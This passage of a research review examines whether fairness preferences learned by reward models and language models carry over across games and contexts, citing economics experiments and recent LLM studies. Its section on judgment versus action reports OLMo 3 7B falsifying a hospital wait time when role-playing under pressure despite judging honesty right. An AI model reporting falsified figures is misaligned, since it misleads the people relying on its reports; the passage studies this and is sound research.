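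The other dictionary covers moral values. Llama-based models ranked words about fairness and authority higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. The result for fairness is less secure than the one for agency and communion. If it reflected a preference for fairness, Llama-based models should also have ranked fairness words lower as answers to "the worst thing", but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

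These rankings don't show that one model family is kinder to strangers. Many communion words describe close relationships, and a reward that favors relatives and friends might do so at a stranger's expense. We also can't infer from a high rank for fairness words how much of ten dollars a user should give away.

The reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves show how long an inherited difference can last. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap in agency and communion between Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. Largely overcoming the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. A reward model built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after about as many. Another developer's reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method deliberately preserved some of the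 base model's abilities.

Inherited values matter most where preference data are scarce. As a simplified example, suppose a base model's starting tendency counts as much as 100 comparisons. One reward model initially gives "share the money" a 40 percent probability of being preferred to "keep it," another gives it 80 percent, and raters choose "share" 60 percent of the time.

| Relevant comparisons | First reward model | Second reward model |
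|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 80% |
| 10 | 42% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 59.8% | 60.2% |

Ten thousand comparisons about sharing would make the choice of base model almost irrelevant, but there may be only ten about sharing money that the other person earned. However, comparisons on one subject can also change scores on another. Presumably few of the 100,000 pairs were about the greatest thing in the world, yet they still reduced the gap. So general data can help with a rare case, but a developer can't know how much without testing.

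### Building group fairness into the reward

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) tries to build fairness into reward model training by adding a penalty to the usual Bradley–Terry method. One version, called demographic parity, compares the average probability that the model gives to people's preferred responses across demographic groups. If this average is higher for one group than for another, the penalty grows until training closes most of the gap. Two other versions also compare the groups, but one accounts for whether the model ranked a pair of responses correctly, and the other for a characteristic that may legitimately matter, such as age.

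One study trained a model on PRISM, a preference dataset with demographic information, and tested it on questions about two people where the text doesn't reveal the answer. The right response is "unknown", and the bias score measures how much a model relies on stereotypes instead.

| Language model | Original bias score | With demographic parity | Lowest of the three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 6.81 |
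| Phi-3 Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 9.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 8.04 |

Gemma's bias score fell by more than half, while its accuracy on these questions fell only from 63.9 to 63.2 percent. But the comparison is with the original language model rather than a reward model trained on the same preferences without the penalty, so some of the improvement may come from ordinary preference training. Choi and colleagues also prove that, apart from a small error, a policy trained on the constrained reward is at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward.

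That guarantee covers only equal treatment of groups. Suppose male and female drivers both prefer the answer "drive off" 70 percent of the time, and a reward model predicts this equally well for both. The model satisfies demographic parity exactly, but the car's owner still gets nothing. The penalty compares one group of raters with another, so it has no term for someone who is harmed by the raters' choices but never rates anything.

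Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, also focus on groups whose preferences are in the data. They learn each group's preferences separately so that the majority doesn't dominate. In a controlled setting, this cut the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. The method could preserve car owners' view, but only if their preferences were collected and they were treated as one of the groups.

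### From a fair statement to a costly choice

Language models can identify the right action and still choose another. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked models what a person in a story should do, and separately put the models in that person's place. In one story, Dana works at a hospital that will get a bonus if its average emergency-room wait is under 30 minutes. The real average is 38 minutes, and the bonus would pay for three jobs, including Dana's. OLMo 3 7B consistently judged that Dana should report 38 minutes, but when it played Dana, it reported 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

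In about 19 percent of the scenarios, OLMo usually took an action it had judged wrong, compared with 10 percent when the stories contained no pressure. Reblitz-Richardson had selected scenarios in which the model's choices were mixed or clearly contradicted its judgment, so 19 percent isn't a general rate. The difference was of borderline statistical significance, but a more sensitive measure based on answer probabilities confirmed it. In the scenarios that set favoring one's own group against a fair allocation, the gap between judgment and action appeared in about five of the 13 written by GPT and none of the 11 written by Claude. These results are too inconsistent to support a conclusion about fairness in particular.

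Meta and the research institute Ai2 each trained a model from the same Llama 3.1 base, and only Meta's showed the gap, so training after the base-model stage made a difference. The experiment shows that good moral judgment in one format is weak evidence about choices in another, but it tested policies, so it doesn't show that reward models have the same problem.

A reward model could score a fair statement highly but give a low score to advice to act on it. ETHICS includes a description of a woman who gets too much change from a clerk and immediately returns it. The five reward models matched such descriptions with the right character traits at least 92.9 percent of the time. If a user got too much change and asks whether to go back, one reward model might score "return it" 2 points above "keep it" whatever the amount. Another might start with the same 2-point lead but subtract 0.05 points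 for every dollar the user gives up.

| Extra change | Chance of preferring "return it", fixed lead | Chance of preferring "return it", lead falls with cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 88% | 88% |
| $20 | 88% | 73% |
| $100 | 88% | 5% |

Both rewards could label the woman in the story "honest", because nobody loses anything by the label. A developer therefore couldn't tell which of the two they had from such items, however many they used. They would have to vary the amount in the user's question and see how the lead changes.

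High accuracy on justice items still helps explain a failure. If a reward model reliably scores fair statements above unfair ones but favors keeping the clerk's $100, it probably doesn't lack a concept of fairness. Training it on more fair and unfair statements is then unlikely to fix the problem, but training it on comparisons in which the fair answer costs the user money might.

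## Whether fairness preferences learned in one game carry over to another

A developer who trains a reward model on comparisons about returning extra change may hope that it will also give sensible scores to advice about dividing an inheritance. That depends on whether the model has learned about fairness in general or only about fairness in shops. Economists face a similar problem when they estimate α and β from a person's choices in one game and use them to predict her choices in another. If her concern for fairness differs from game to game, a reward learned from one game alone can't reliably predict her behavior in another.

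### The same people in four games

Most tests of the Fehr–Schmidt formula compare different groups of people. For example, one group plays the ultimatum game, another plays a public goods game, and economists check whether one distribution of α and β fits both. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, instead had the same 72 people play four games. Participants learned nothing about each other's choices until the end, when the experimenters drew one game at random and paid them for it.

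Two of the games supplied the parameters α and β. A participant's α came from the smallest offer they would accept as the responder in a £20 ultimatum game. Someone who accepts £6 but rejects £5 has an α between 0.5 and 0.75. For β, each participant chose 21 times between taking £20 with nothing for the other player and having both players receive the same amount, which ranged from £0 to £20. Someone who prefers £14 each to the £20, but not £13 each, has a β between 0.3 and 0.35.

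The other two games could then test the formula. In a prisoner's dilemma with turns, a player whose partner has cooperated can cooperate too, which gives them £14 each, or defect, which gives her £17 and her partner £7. Defecting is worth 17 − 10β to her under the formula, so she should cooperate if β is above 0.3. In the public goods game, every pound in the common pot returns 70 pence to each of the two players. A player who contributes a pound less than her partner gains 30 pence and ends up a pound ahead, so the threshold is again 0.3. Anyone who chose £14 each over £20 for herself should also cooperate if her partner has, and match her partner's contribution.

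Blanco and colleagues found that the formula predicted the behavior of the group fairly well but often failed for individuals. An invented example shows how both can be true. Out of 100 players, 40 have a β above 0.3 and 40 cooperate, but the two facts are unrelated:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| β above 0.3 | 16 | 24 |
| β below 0.3 | 24 | 36 |

The formula correctly predicts that 40 of the 100 people will cooperate, but its predictions for individuals are correct for only 52. Ignoring β and predicting that everybody will defect would be correct for 60.

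Blanco and colleagues suggest that the formula captures different motives in different games, and that these motives are only weakly related within a person. For example, a responder's α may partly measure her anger at low offers, which poorly predicts whether she will put money in a pot. Earlier experiments had found that most people choose consistently across many versions of the dictator game, so the inconsistency seems to arise when the type of game changes. Some of the inconsistency is probably noise. Participants played each game only once, and 11 of the 72 made choices that didn't yield a single value for α or β.

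Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk reported a more favorable result in 2019. They collected many more choices from each person and used a formula that accounts for reciprocity as well as whether a person is ahead or behind. Their participants fell into three types, which remained stable over several months, and the estimated preferences helped predict behavior in separate games involving trust, rewards and punishments. The additional data and the richer formula may both have improved the predictions.

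Failures to predict individuals' choices matter more for some applications than for others. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices of many raters needs to predict the group's choices, and the human evidence for that is encouraging. But a chatbot that inferred one user's sense of fairness from how she splits restaurant bills, then applied it to her divorce, would rely on the type of prediction that often failed.

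### Learning another person's preferences

People can learn someone else's sense of fairness from examples and apply it to new cases, at least when those cases are similar to the examples. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* reports two experiments, each with 200 Americans, who played the ultimatum game as responders. They first answered offers for themselves. They then answered for another player, called the Teacher, and found out after each decision what the Teacher would have preferred. Finally, they played for themselves again.

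Some offers favored the responder, such as 70 cents out of a dollar. People rarely reject such an offer on the grounds that the proposer keeps only 30 cents, but half of the participants had a Teacher who usually did. In the second experiment, participants got feedback on moderately unequal offers like this one but never on a 90-cent offer. Those whose Teacher rejected generous offers still became more willing to reject 90 cents, both for the Teacher and later for themselves. Their own rejection rate for that offer rose by about 12 percentage points relative to participants whose Teacher accepted generous offers.

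The Fehr–Schmidt formula shows why the lesson could carry over. Accepting 70 cents puts a responder 40 cents ahead, so she rejects it only if β is above 70/40, or 1.75. Accepting 90 cents puts her 80 cents ahead, so she rejects it if β is above 90/80, or about 1.13. A learner who has inferred the Teacher's β from the 70-cent offers can therefore predict the Teacher's response to 90 cents. A learner who had only memorized an answer for each offer would have no basis for that prediction. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is below 1, so this Teacher was unusual.

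The researchers fitted both kinds of learner to the participants' decisions. A model that updates its estimates of the Teacher's α and β after each round fitted best. It even outperformed a model that learns a value for each offer and applies what it learns to similar offers.

This is a small step, from a lopsided offer to a more lopsided one in the same game. The experiment also had no neutral Teacher, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the other group learning to accept generous offers without guilt. The journal's editors raised this problem and rated the evidence incomplete.

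If people do learn this way, they may have an advantage over a reward model. Once they have estimated the formula's two parameters, α and β, they can evaluate every possible offer. A reward model built on a language model has no such parameters to estimate. It could learn something equivalent or separate facts about 70-cent offers, and both would fit the same training comparisons.

### A reward inferred from a kitchen game

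Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether a reward inferred from human behavior carries over to new situations in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*. They recruited 300 people in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks make onion soup in adjoining kitchens and earn 10 points for each bowl they deliver. The cook on the left has onions near the stove, while the cook on the right has to walk much further for them. The left cook can help by leaving an onion on a counter between the kitchens, but this takes time away from making their own soup.

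Each participant played three one-minute rounds. In rounds 1 and 3 they were the left cook, and a bot on the right called for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed. In round 2 they were the right cook, and a bot on the left gave onions to only half of them. In round 1, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per bowl of soup and White participants shared 0.14. In round 3, participants who had received help shared about twice as much as they had in round 1, while the others barely changed how much they shared.

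Oliveira and colleagues then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function for each group. They used 2,958 short sequences that began when a player picked up an onion and ended when the player put it in a pot or on the shared counter. The player shared the onion in 476 sequences (16 percent). The reward function inferred from Latino players gave more weight to an onion on the shared counter than the reward function inferred from White players did.

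The transfer test used six rearranged kitchens, without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three layouts, more steps in two and about the same number in one. In all six, sharing had a higher value relative to cooking under the reward learned from Latino players than under the one learned from White players. The difference between the groups therefore persisted when the effort of helping changed. However, the paper reports no human play in the new layouts, so it isn't known whether people would have shared as much there as the learned rewards imply.

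The learned rewards also couldn't represent the biggest change in the players' behavior. All the training data came from round 1, before anyone had received help, and none of the 18 numbers describing the state of the game recorded whether the player had been helped earlier. Adding the round 3 data wouldn't have fixed this. If everyone started at about 0.18 onions per bowl, the overall average, and the helped players doubled that to 0.36, a reward with no input for help would end up near 0.27, which fits neither group.

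The helped players may not have been returning a favor. They had also seen a demonstration of how the shared counter works, and some may have copied it without feeling grateful. Either way, their behavior depended on something the reward's inputs left out.

The inputs also left out both cooks' scores, so the reward could not represent inequity aversion. It could assign value to an onion on the counter, but not to a smaller gap in points. Moving the stove can't reveal this limitation, because the left cook still has an onion to give and the right cook still needs one. A harder test would put the right cook ahead in points. Someone who dislikes inequality should then stop sharing, but a reward for onions on the counter would still favor it.

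The players gave up very little by helping. They received a flat two dollars for taking part, so giving away an onion lost them seconds and points but no money. The recipient was always a bot. The group averages also don't show most of the variation between players. Gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8 percent of the differences in how much people shared.

### Copying the most common answer

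Developers can also skip the reward and train a language model directly on people's judgments. *Fair Like Us* tried this after comparing models with 150 people, who each answered ten questions about treasure that four pirates had divided among themselves. The models answered the same questions.

Some participants knew how much each pirate valued the bundles and could swap their own bundle for another. When a swap would benefit both sides, people made it less than half the time, while every model did so more than 80 percent of the time. But a substantial number of people also made swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, which most of the models never did. In these choices, the models seem to have learned to value mutual benefit but not to give something up for others.

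The researchers then fine-tuned two of the models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, on the human answers. Phi-4 got better at predicting whether people would call their share acceptable, but mostly by always giving the most common answer rather than by distinguishing fair divisions from unfair ones. Gemma's accuracy fell by more than 40 percent on questions about swapping. *Fair Like Us* attributes these results to the small size of the existing data sets and doesn't conclude that fine-tuning fails in general.

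Accuracy is a poor measure of whether fairness preferences carry over between games, because it rewards always predicting the majority's choice. If 70 people out of 100 accept a certain share, a model that always predicts "accept" is right 70 percent of the time. A model that predicts "accept" at random 70 percent of the time matches the group's acceptance rate but is right about only 58 percent of individuals (0.7² + 0.3²). The first model will also score well on any new game in which most people accept, but it will fail badly when most people reject.

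Even people's fairness judgments depend on the type of question. Participants called their share acceptable 73 percent of the time, but when other participants chose between keeping their share and swapping it, they kept it only 31 percent of the time. People can find a share acceptable and still prefer another. A developer who trained a reward model on answers to "Is this fair?" and used it to predict who will ask for a better deal would therefore overestimate how content people are, even if the model fitted its training data perfectly.

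### Instructions that fit and instructions that transfer

Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, looked for instructions that make a language model predict human behavior in new games. They give the example of an imaginary $20 dictator game in which people give between $6 and $9. An instruction to give a random amount between $6 and $9 fits these gifts perfectly, and an instruction to be "self-interested but fair" might fit them equally well. But the first instruction makes no sense in a $5 game. The choice between inequity aversion and altruism posed the same problem.

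They solve this by taking the candidate instructions from an established theory and checking the fitted instructions on a different game before using them on a new one. Randomly splitting one game's data isn't enough, because an instruction like "between $6 and $9" would pass that test too.

To model fairness, Manning and Horton started with six of Charness and Rabin's dictator games. They told GPT-4o how much it cared, on a scale from 1 to 10, about the total payoff, its own payoff and equality, and searched for the settings that best reproduced people's choices. This produced a mixture of three simulated players: one that cared strongly about all three, one that cared little about any of them, and one that cared almost only about its own payoff. They checked this mixture on 20 of Charness and Rabin's two-stage games, in which one player can choose an outcome or leave the decision to the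 other. They then tested it on eight new three-player games, for which they recruited 494 people.

The table shows the average error in predicting how many people would choose each option.

| Games | GPT-4o without instructions | GPT-4o with fitted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Six dictator games used for fitting | 42 points | 20 points |
| Two-stage games, first player | 52 points | 17 points |
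| Two-stage games, second player | 29 points | 15 points |
| Eight new three-player games | 26 points | 21 points |

The fitted instructions reduced the error by about a fifth in the new games, instead of by half or more. This is mainly because GPT-4o without instructions already had a lower error in the new games than in most of the others. With the fitted instructions, the error stayed between 15 and 21 points across all the games, so what the model had gained from the dictator games mostly carried over.

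An error of 21 points is still large. People were fairly evenly divided in seven of the three-player games and unanimous in the eighth. Predicting an even split every time would be off by 50 points in the unanimous game, but its average error would be lower than that of the fitted instructions if the other seven games were, on average, within about 16 points of an even split. Manning and Horton compared their method with other ways of prompting GPT-4o, which is a weaker test than comparing it with always predicting an even split.

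They also tried fitting fondness for the sitcom *New Girl*, enthusiasm for taxidermy and ability to swim, traits that have nothing to do with sharing. No combination of these fitted the original dictator games better than GPT-4o did without instructions. The fairness experiments therefore never compared a theory-based instruction with an arbitrary one that fitted equally well.

That comparison comes from a different kind of game, the 11–20 game, in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and get what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra, so doing well depends on guessing how far ahead the other player is thinking. Manning and Horton found two mixtures of simulated players that fitted the human choices. In one, the instructions described how many steps ahead each player reasons. In the other, each player always picked a particular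 number, and the fit was perfect because the researchers could choose how many players picked each number. When the rules changed, the reasoning mixture came much closer to people's choices than GPT-4o without instructions did, while the fixed-number mixture did worse than GPT-4o.

The reasoning instructions also improved predictions in a much larger test, with 1,500 games drawn at random from a collection of 883,320. With the instructions, GPT-4o gave people's actual choices an average of 1.54 times the probability it gave them without instructions. However, these games measure strategic reasoning rather than fairness. Only the dictator experiments bear on whether concern for other people carries over, and the improvement there was much smaller.

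Isaiah Andrews and colleagues tested how well models trained on some data sets of risky choices predict choices in others. In these data, people valued lotteries that affected nobody else. Flexible machine-learning algorithms predicted better than standard economic models when training and test data came from the same source, but the economic models predicted better on data from new sources. If fairness works the same way, a neural reward model could predict better than the Fehr–Schmidt formula on the game it was trained on but worse on another, and a developer who tested only on the first game would choose the wrong model.

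### When models share in tests but not in games

Language models also have to choose for themselves when they act as agents, and a developer might try to measure their preferences beforehand. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested whether such measurements predict a model's later behavior. They gave Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 15 choice tasks, most adapted from experiments on people. The models also played three games lasting up to five rounds against partners who followed a fixed rule, which the prompt disclosed.

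One was a public goods game. In another, both players risked losing money if they didn't jointly contribute enough, and in the third they took what they wanted from a shared resource that could run out. All three also had consequences for the environment. Abels and colleagues inferred a utility function from the choices in each setting. Leaving out the environment, it is

U = m[(1 − a)x + ay] − e|x − y|

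where x is the model's own payoff and y its partner's. The parameter m is the weight on money, a is the partner's share of that weight, and e is the dislike of a gap in either direction. The researchers estimated these together with a model of imperfect decision-making, so that they wouldn't mistake poor planning for selfishness.

In the choice tasks, all three models gave their partner's payoff about the same weight as their own (a near 0.5), but in all three games a was close to zero. This difference can change what a model should do. In the last round of a public goods game where each token contributed returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.7 to the partner, the model loses 0.4 tokens for each one it contributes and its partner gains 0.7. With equal weights, contributing a token is worth 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.7, or +0.15, so the model should contribute everything it has, but with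 a at zero it is worth −0.4, so the model should contribute nothing.

The difference appeared in the models' behavior as well as in the estimates. The models earned more for themselves in the games than the utilities fitted to the choice tasks predicted. This held even in final rounds, where there is nothing left to plan for, so difficulty with thinking ahead can't be the whole explanation. Abels and colleagues suggest that further experiments vary the number of competing goals separately from how the prompt presents them.

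Transfer between games worked better. The researchers also gave the models 24 sets of instructions about what to value, such as the partner's earnings or equality, and then used the utility and decision-making parameters from one game to predict choices in another. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as those that assumed the model would follow its instructions perfectly. Parameters from the game with a risk of joint loss were the best at predicting the other two games. For all three models, parameters from the shared-resource game predicted who gained what in the public goods game less accurately than the instructions did.

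Part of this success may come from the prompts, because a model instructed to care only about its partner received the same instructions in both games. Without such instructions, the models were still consistently selfish across the games, but the weight they put on the environment varied.

Without special instructions, the estimates of e were close to zero everywhere, but they don't necessarily mean that the models didn't care about inequality. The formula uses one number for both being behind and being ahead, so a model that disliked being behind and enjoyed being ahead could have the same estimate as one that was indifferent to both. A single number would also miss the drop in concern that people show once they fall behind.

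Similarly, a reward learned from people may do well on many similar tests, but that success may not extend to a game. All 15 tasks were single decisions with the payoffs stated in the prompt, so a developer could have passed a model on every one and still been surprised by how it played a game. People may differ from the models here, and Abels and colleagues didn't run the same comparison on human players.

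### From bargaining games to cars and prices

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested agents on tasks much further from the training games. Instead of human choices, they started with two utility functions, one that counts only the agent's own payoff and one that adds what Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe called κ, a moral concern for what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They calculated the best choices under each function in games such as the prisoner's dilemma and fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers. They then asked the two agents about self-driving cars and had them set prices for competing firms.

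Both agents agreed that a self-driving car should save as many lives as possible, even if that meant sacrificing its passengers. The self-interested agent became less willing to buy such a car when its family members would be riding in it, while the moral agent's answer didn't depend on who the passengers were. Training on a small set of games had therefore changed the agents' answers on a very different subject.

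However, the utility function may not be what carried over. The self-interested function counts only the agent's own payoff, and a prisoner's dilemma doesn't involve relatives. GPT-4o presumably already associated self-interest with protecting one's family, and the fine-tuning brought out that association. This is both useful and risky for a developer, because the behavior in the new setting came partly from data that the fine-tuning didn't include.

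The prices are harder to reconcile with the training. When the prompt emphasized competition, the self-interested agent charged the price that standard theory predicts for two selfish competitors, and the moral agent charged much less. When the prompt encouraged collusion, both charged more than that, but the moral agent still charged less than the self-interested one. If the moral utility function covers only the two firms, it recommends charging more than a selfish seller would, even though lower prices seem fair to customers. Two sellers who both charge a high price earn more than two who both charge a low one, so a seller who asks what would happen if her rival did the same thing has a reason to raise her price.

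The agent might have counted customers among the people its rule protects, or it might have learned from the games to act in a way that people would call moral. Customers would welcome either. But a developer who used the agent's utility function to predict its prices would have got the direction of the change wrong. The training transferred in the sense that it changed behavior in settings very different from the games, but knowing the exact utility function behind the training examples was not enough to predict how behavior would change.

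### Distance from the training data

The table orders the studies by how much the test differed from the training, starting with the most similar. The order in the middle is a matter of judgment, because there is no common scale for comparing a test that involves a third player with one that uses a new kind of dilemma.

| Study | Where the test took place | Does it test a learned reward? |
|---|---|---|
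| *Fair Like Us* | The same kind of division | No, it trains a language model on people's answers |
| *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* | More extreme offers in the same game | No, people do the learning |
| Oliveira and colleagues | Six new layouts of the same kitchen | Yes, one inferred from people's actions |
| Manning and Horton (fairness only) | Dictator games with a second stage or a third player | Partly, by fitting numbers in a prompt to people's choices |
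| Blanco and colleagues | From ultimatum and dictator games to cooperation games | Nearly, by fitting a utility function to each person |
| Abels and colleagues | From choice tasks to games, and between games | Yes, but one inferred from language models' actions |
| Lu and colleagues | From games to self-driving cars and prices | No, it starts from a known utility function |

The kitchen game provides the most direct test of a reward learned from people, but that test is also one of the least demanding. The most distant test didn't involve learning a reward from people. None of the seven studies tested the kind of reward model that developers use to train chatbots. The tests between these two give some support for transfer among similar games, provided that the learner has a suitable set of motives. They give much less support for predicting what a particular person will do, or for predicting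 behavior in a game from isolated choices.

These tests also mostly examine whether preferences carry over to unfamiliar situations, not whether they extend to strangers. The rules, the payoffs or the layout changed, but in most of them the other party was still an anonymous player, a bot or a partner with a fixed script. The main exception is the self-driving car, where the passengers could be family members, and there the two agents gave different answers. A reward that predicted gifts to anonymous players in all of these games could still mispredict how much less a person would give to an anonymous player than to her sister.

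## Whether laboratory games are a suitable standard for reward models

Any test of whether fairness preferences carry over needs a standard of correct behavior, which has mostly come from economists' games. Critics could object that people behave differently outside the laboratory, that their behavior isn't worth copying, that language models' training data already describes the games, or that people disagree too much for one answer to be correct.

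### Do games predict conduct outside the laboratory?

For *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) recruited 363 people for three sessions in one week at the London School of Economics. In the second session, they played seven games, including dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. In the third, they did an unrelated task, collected £30 in notes and coins, and met a research assistant on their way out. The assistant asked for help with two boxes, asked to borrow a phone, or collected money for a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory itself.

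Most people carried the boxes (88 percent) and a third gave to the environmental charity, but their choices in the games predicted almost none of this. Of 48 correlations between a game decision and a field behavior, one was statistically significant, and about two would be expected by chance. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, a summary of the published version, reports one significant correlation out of 40, and none after correcting for the number of tests. About two thirds of the correlations between decisions in different games were significant, so the participants weren't playing at random.

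With only 44 to 73 people in each situation, though, the experiment could easily miss a weak relationship. The published version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019), added a meta-analysis of earlier studies. The average correlation in those studies was 0.14, according to *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023). If the true correlation were 0.14, a sample of 50 would give a significant result only about one time in six. But a correlation of that size accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation between people, and publication bias may have inflated the estimate.

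A much larger study, *Inequality aversion predicts support for public and private redistribution* (Epper, Fehr and colleagues, 2024), did find a relationship. It measured about 9,000 Danes' aversion to being ahead of others and to being behind them, then matched the results to tax records of donations to humanitarian aid. In theory, the two aversions should have opposite effects, because a donation narrows the gap with someone poorer but leaves the donor further behind everyone richer. People with the highest aversion to being ahead were 8 percentage points more likely to donate than those with the lowest, and people with the highest aversion to being behind were 5.5 points less likely. The difference between the top and bottom of the income distribution was 4.5 points. By a rough calculation, however, even the 8-point difference amounts to a correlation below 0.1. The formula can therefore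 hold across a population and still be of little use for predicting whether a particular Dane will donate.

Dictator games predict giving in the field much better when they resemble the field situation. Wang and Navarro-Martinez had people play dictator games with €5, then compared their gifts with what they gave a charity collector on campus a few days later. Each game in the table keeps the changes made in the previous one.

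| Game | Average gift | Correlation with donation on campus |
|---|---|---|
| Standard game with another participant | €1.38 | 0.21 |
| The recipient is a charity | €2.24 | 0.18 |
| The player earns the €5 first | €1.34 | 0.58 |
| A collector asks for the money in person | €1.21 | 0.65 |

The source of the money made the biggest difference. The 0.65 is less impressive than it looks, because by then the game was almost the same as the field situation, including the wording of the request. None of these changes made the games better at predicting who would look up volunteering opportunities.

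A single good deed also depends on chance circumstances, such as whether someone is late for a train. In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (2023), Wang and Navarro-Martinez tracked people's helpfulness for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. The more acts and rounds they combined, the better the games predicted helpfulness. As an illustration, if a game correlates at 0.14 with each act and the acts correlate at 0.1 with each other, the game correlates at about 0.35 with the average of 14 acts.

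Economists haven't agreed on which field behaviors the games ought to predict. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, point out that this makes it easy to dismiss failed predictions and claim successful ones. Among papers in leading journals that named a setting, only 32 percent mentioned social and household interactions, the most common choice. Charity, the source of much of the evidence above, appeared in 21 percent.

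The best defense of laboratory games as a standard for reward models is that these correlations compare people, whereas a test of a reward model can compare conditions. The people who give most in a dictator game may not be the ones who carry boxes, but nearly everyone might still give less when the money is their own. When Wang and Navarro-Martinez made players earn their €5, the share who gave the charity nothing rose from 15 to 47 percent, close to the share of about half who gave the collector nothing on campus. A condition that economists had already studied in the laboratory thus brought the game closer to behavior outside it. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2025) reviews other topics on which laboratory and field evidence agree, such as the effect of unequal wages on morale. The amounts people give are less reliable, since Benz and Meier found that people behave more generously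 in experiments than in ordinary decisions about charity.

### Should a reward model copy people at all?

A reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would also reproduce their spite, their favoritism and their habit of not looking at a stranger's payoff. If a developer trained a chatbot on the model's scores, the chatbot would give worse advice because the model had reproduced these faults accurately.

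In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for most AI systems. They say that people construct preferences from their values and social norms, and that the results vary with context, so a reward fitted in one context is unlikely to hold in another. They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. For a general assistant, they propose alignment with norms for the assistant's role, which the people affected should negotiate. They suggest that a good assistant respects other people's interests and doesn't assume that a person's preferences in one context apply in another. They add that existing training already partly follows this approach, because raters judge responses by criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness, not by what they want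 for themselves.

This would also change whose ratings count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a developer might choose raters from the people a harm affects most directly, or in some cases give those people a veto. The owner of the scraped car might then have more influence than the driver on whether a chatbot tells the driver to leave a note.

In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose using laboratory games as a safety test. Before a company deploys a model, an evaluator would estimate its utility function from how it plays and compare this with people's. The company could also fine-tune the model toward a chosen utility function. A company whose model passed might get some legal protection if the model later caused harm. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o's aversion to being ahead was 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people, while its aversion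 to being behind was close to theirs (0.18 and 0.16). Fine-tuning on a utility function with a moral concern raised the model's score for resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards from 0.22 to 0.84, although the games did not involve such attempts.

The two proposals conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues use people as a comparison and don't claim that human averages are ideal. They suggest that public bodies could set different standards for pricing agents and for agents that allocate benefits. A public body could base its standard on endorsed norms. The remaining dispute is whether a utility function can describe good conduct across contexts. Chen and colleagues partly concede that it cannot, because their certificate would cover one model version in one domain with one system prompt, and changing any of these would require a new test.

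The choice of standard determines what counts as a failure. Suppose a model gives a stranger $5 out of $10, as the Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts when β is 0.67. By Engel's average, a person would give $2.83. Models often differ from people in this way. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies and finds that language models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to standard theory than people are, though several of the studies used models as old as GPT-3.5. The $5 is about what people gave relatives in an experiment by Avner Ben-Ner and Amit Kramer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice and Empirical Moral Psychology* describes. People in that experiment gave $4.91 to relatives and $2.49 to someone with no particular connection to them.

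| What the user wants from the model | Standard | Is $5 a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction of what a stranger will give her | What people do | Yes, it is $2.17 too high |
| Advice on what would be a fair gift | What people judge appropriate | No, people approve most of an equal split |
| An agent that spends her money for her | What she has authorized | Yes, unless she agreed to it |

The second answer relies on the approval ratings in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers might dispute the assumption that an equal split is the fair one, and some cultures may not share it.

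How a model responds to a change in circumstances is easier to judge than the size of the gift it recommends. A model that recommends giving half whether the user won the money in a raffle or earned it by working overtime fails the first two standards, because who earned the money affects both what people do and what they think is right. Being unobserved also affects what people do, but hardly anyone would defend it as a reason to give less. A reward model built to predict behavior should therefore account for both who earned the money and being watched, while one built to train an adviser should ignore whether anyone is watching.

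### Has the model simply read about the game?

Language models are trained on a lot of writing about the ultimatum game, so one that recommends offering $4 may be weighing the other player's interests or repeating a textbook answer.

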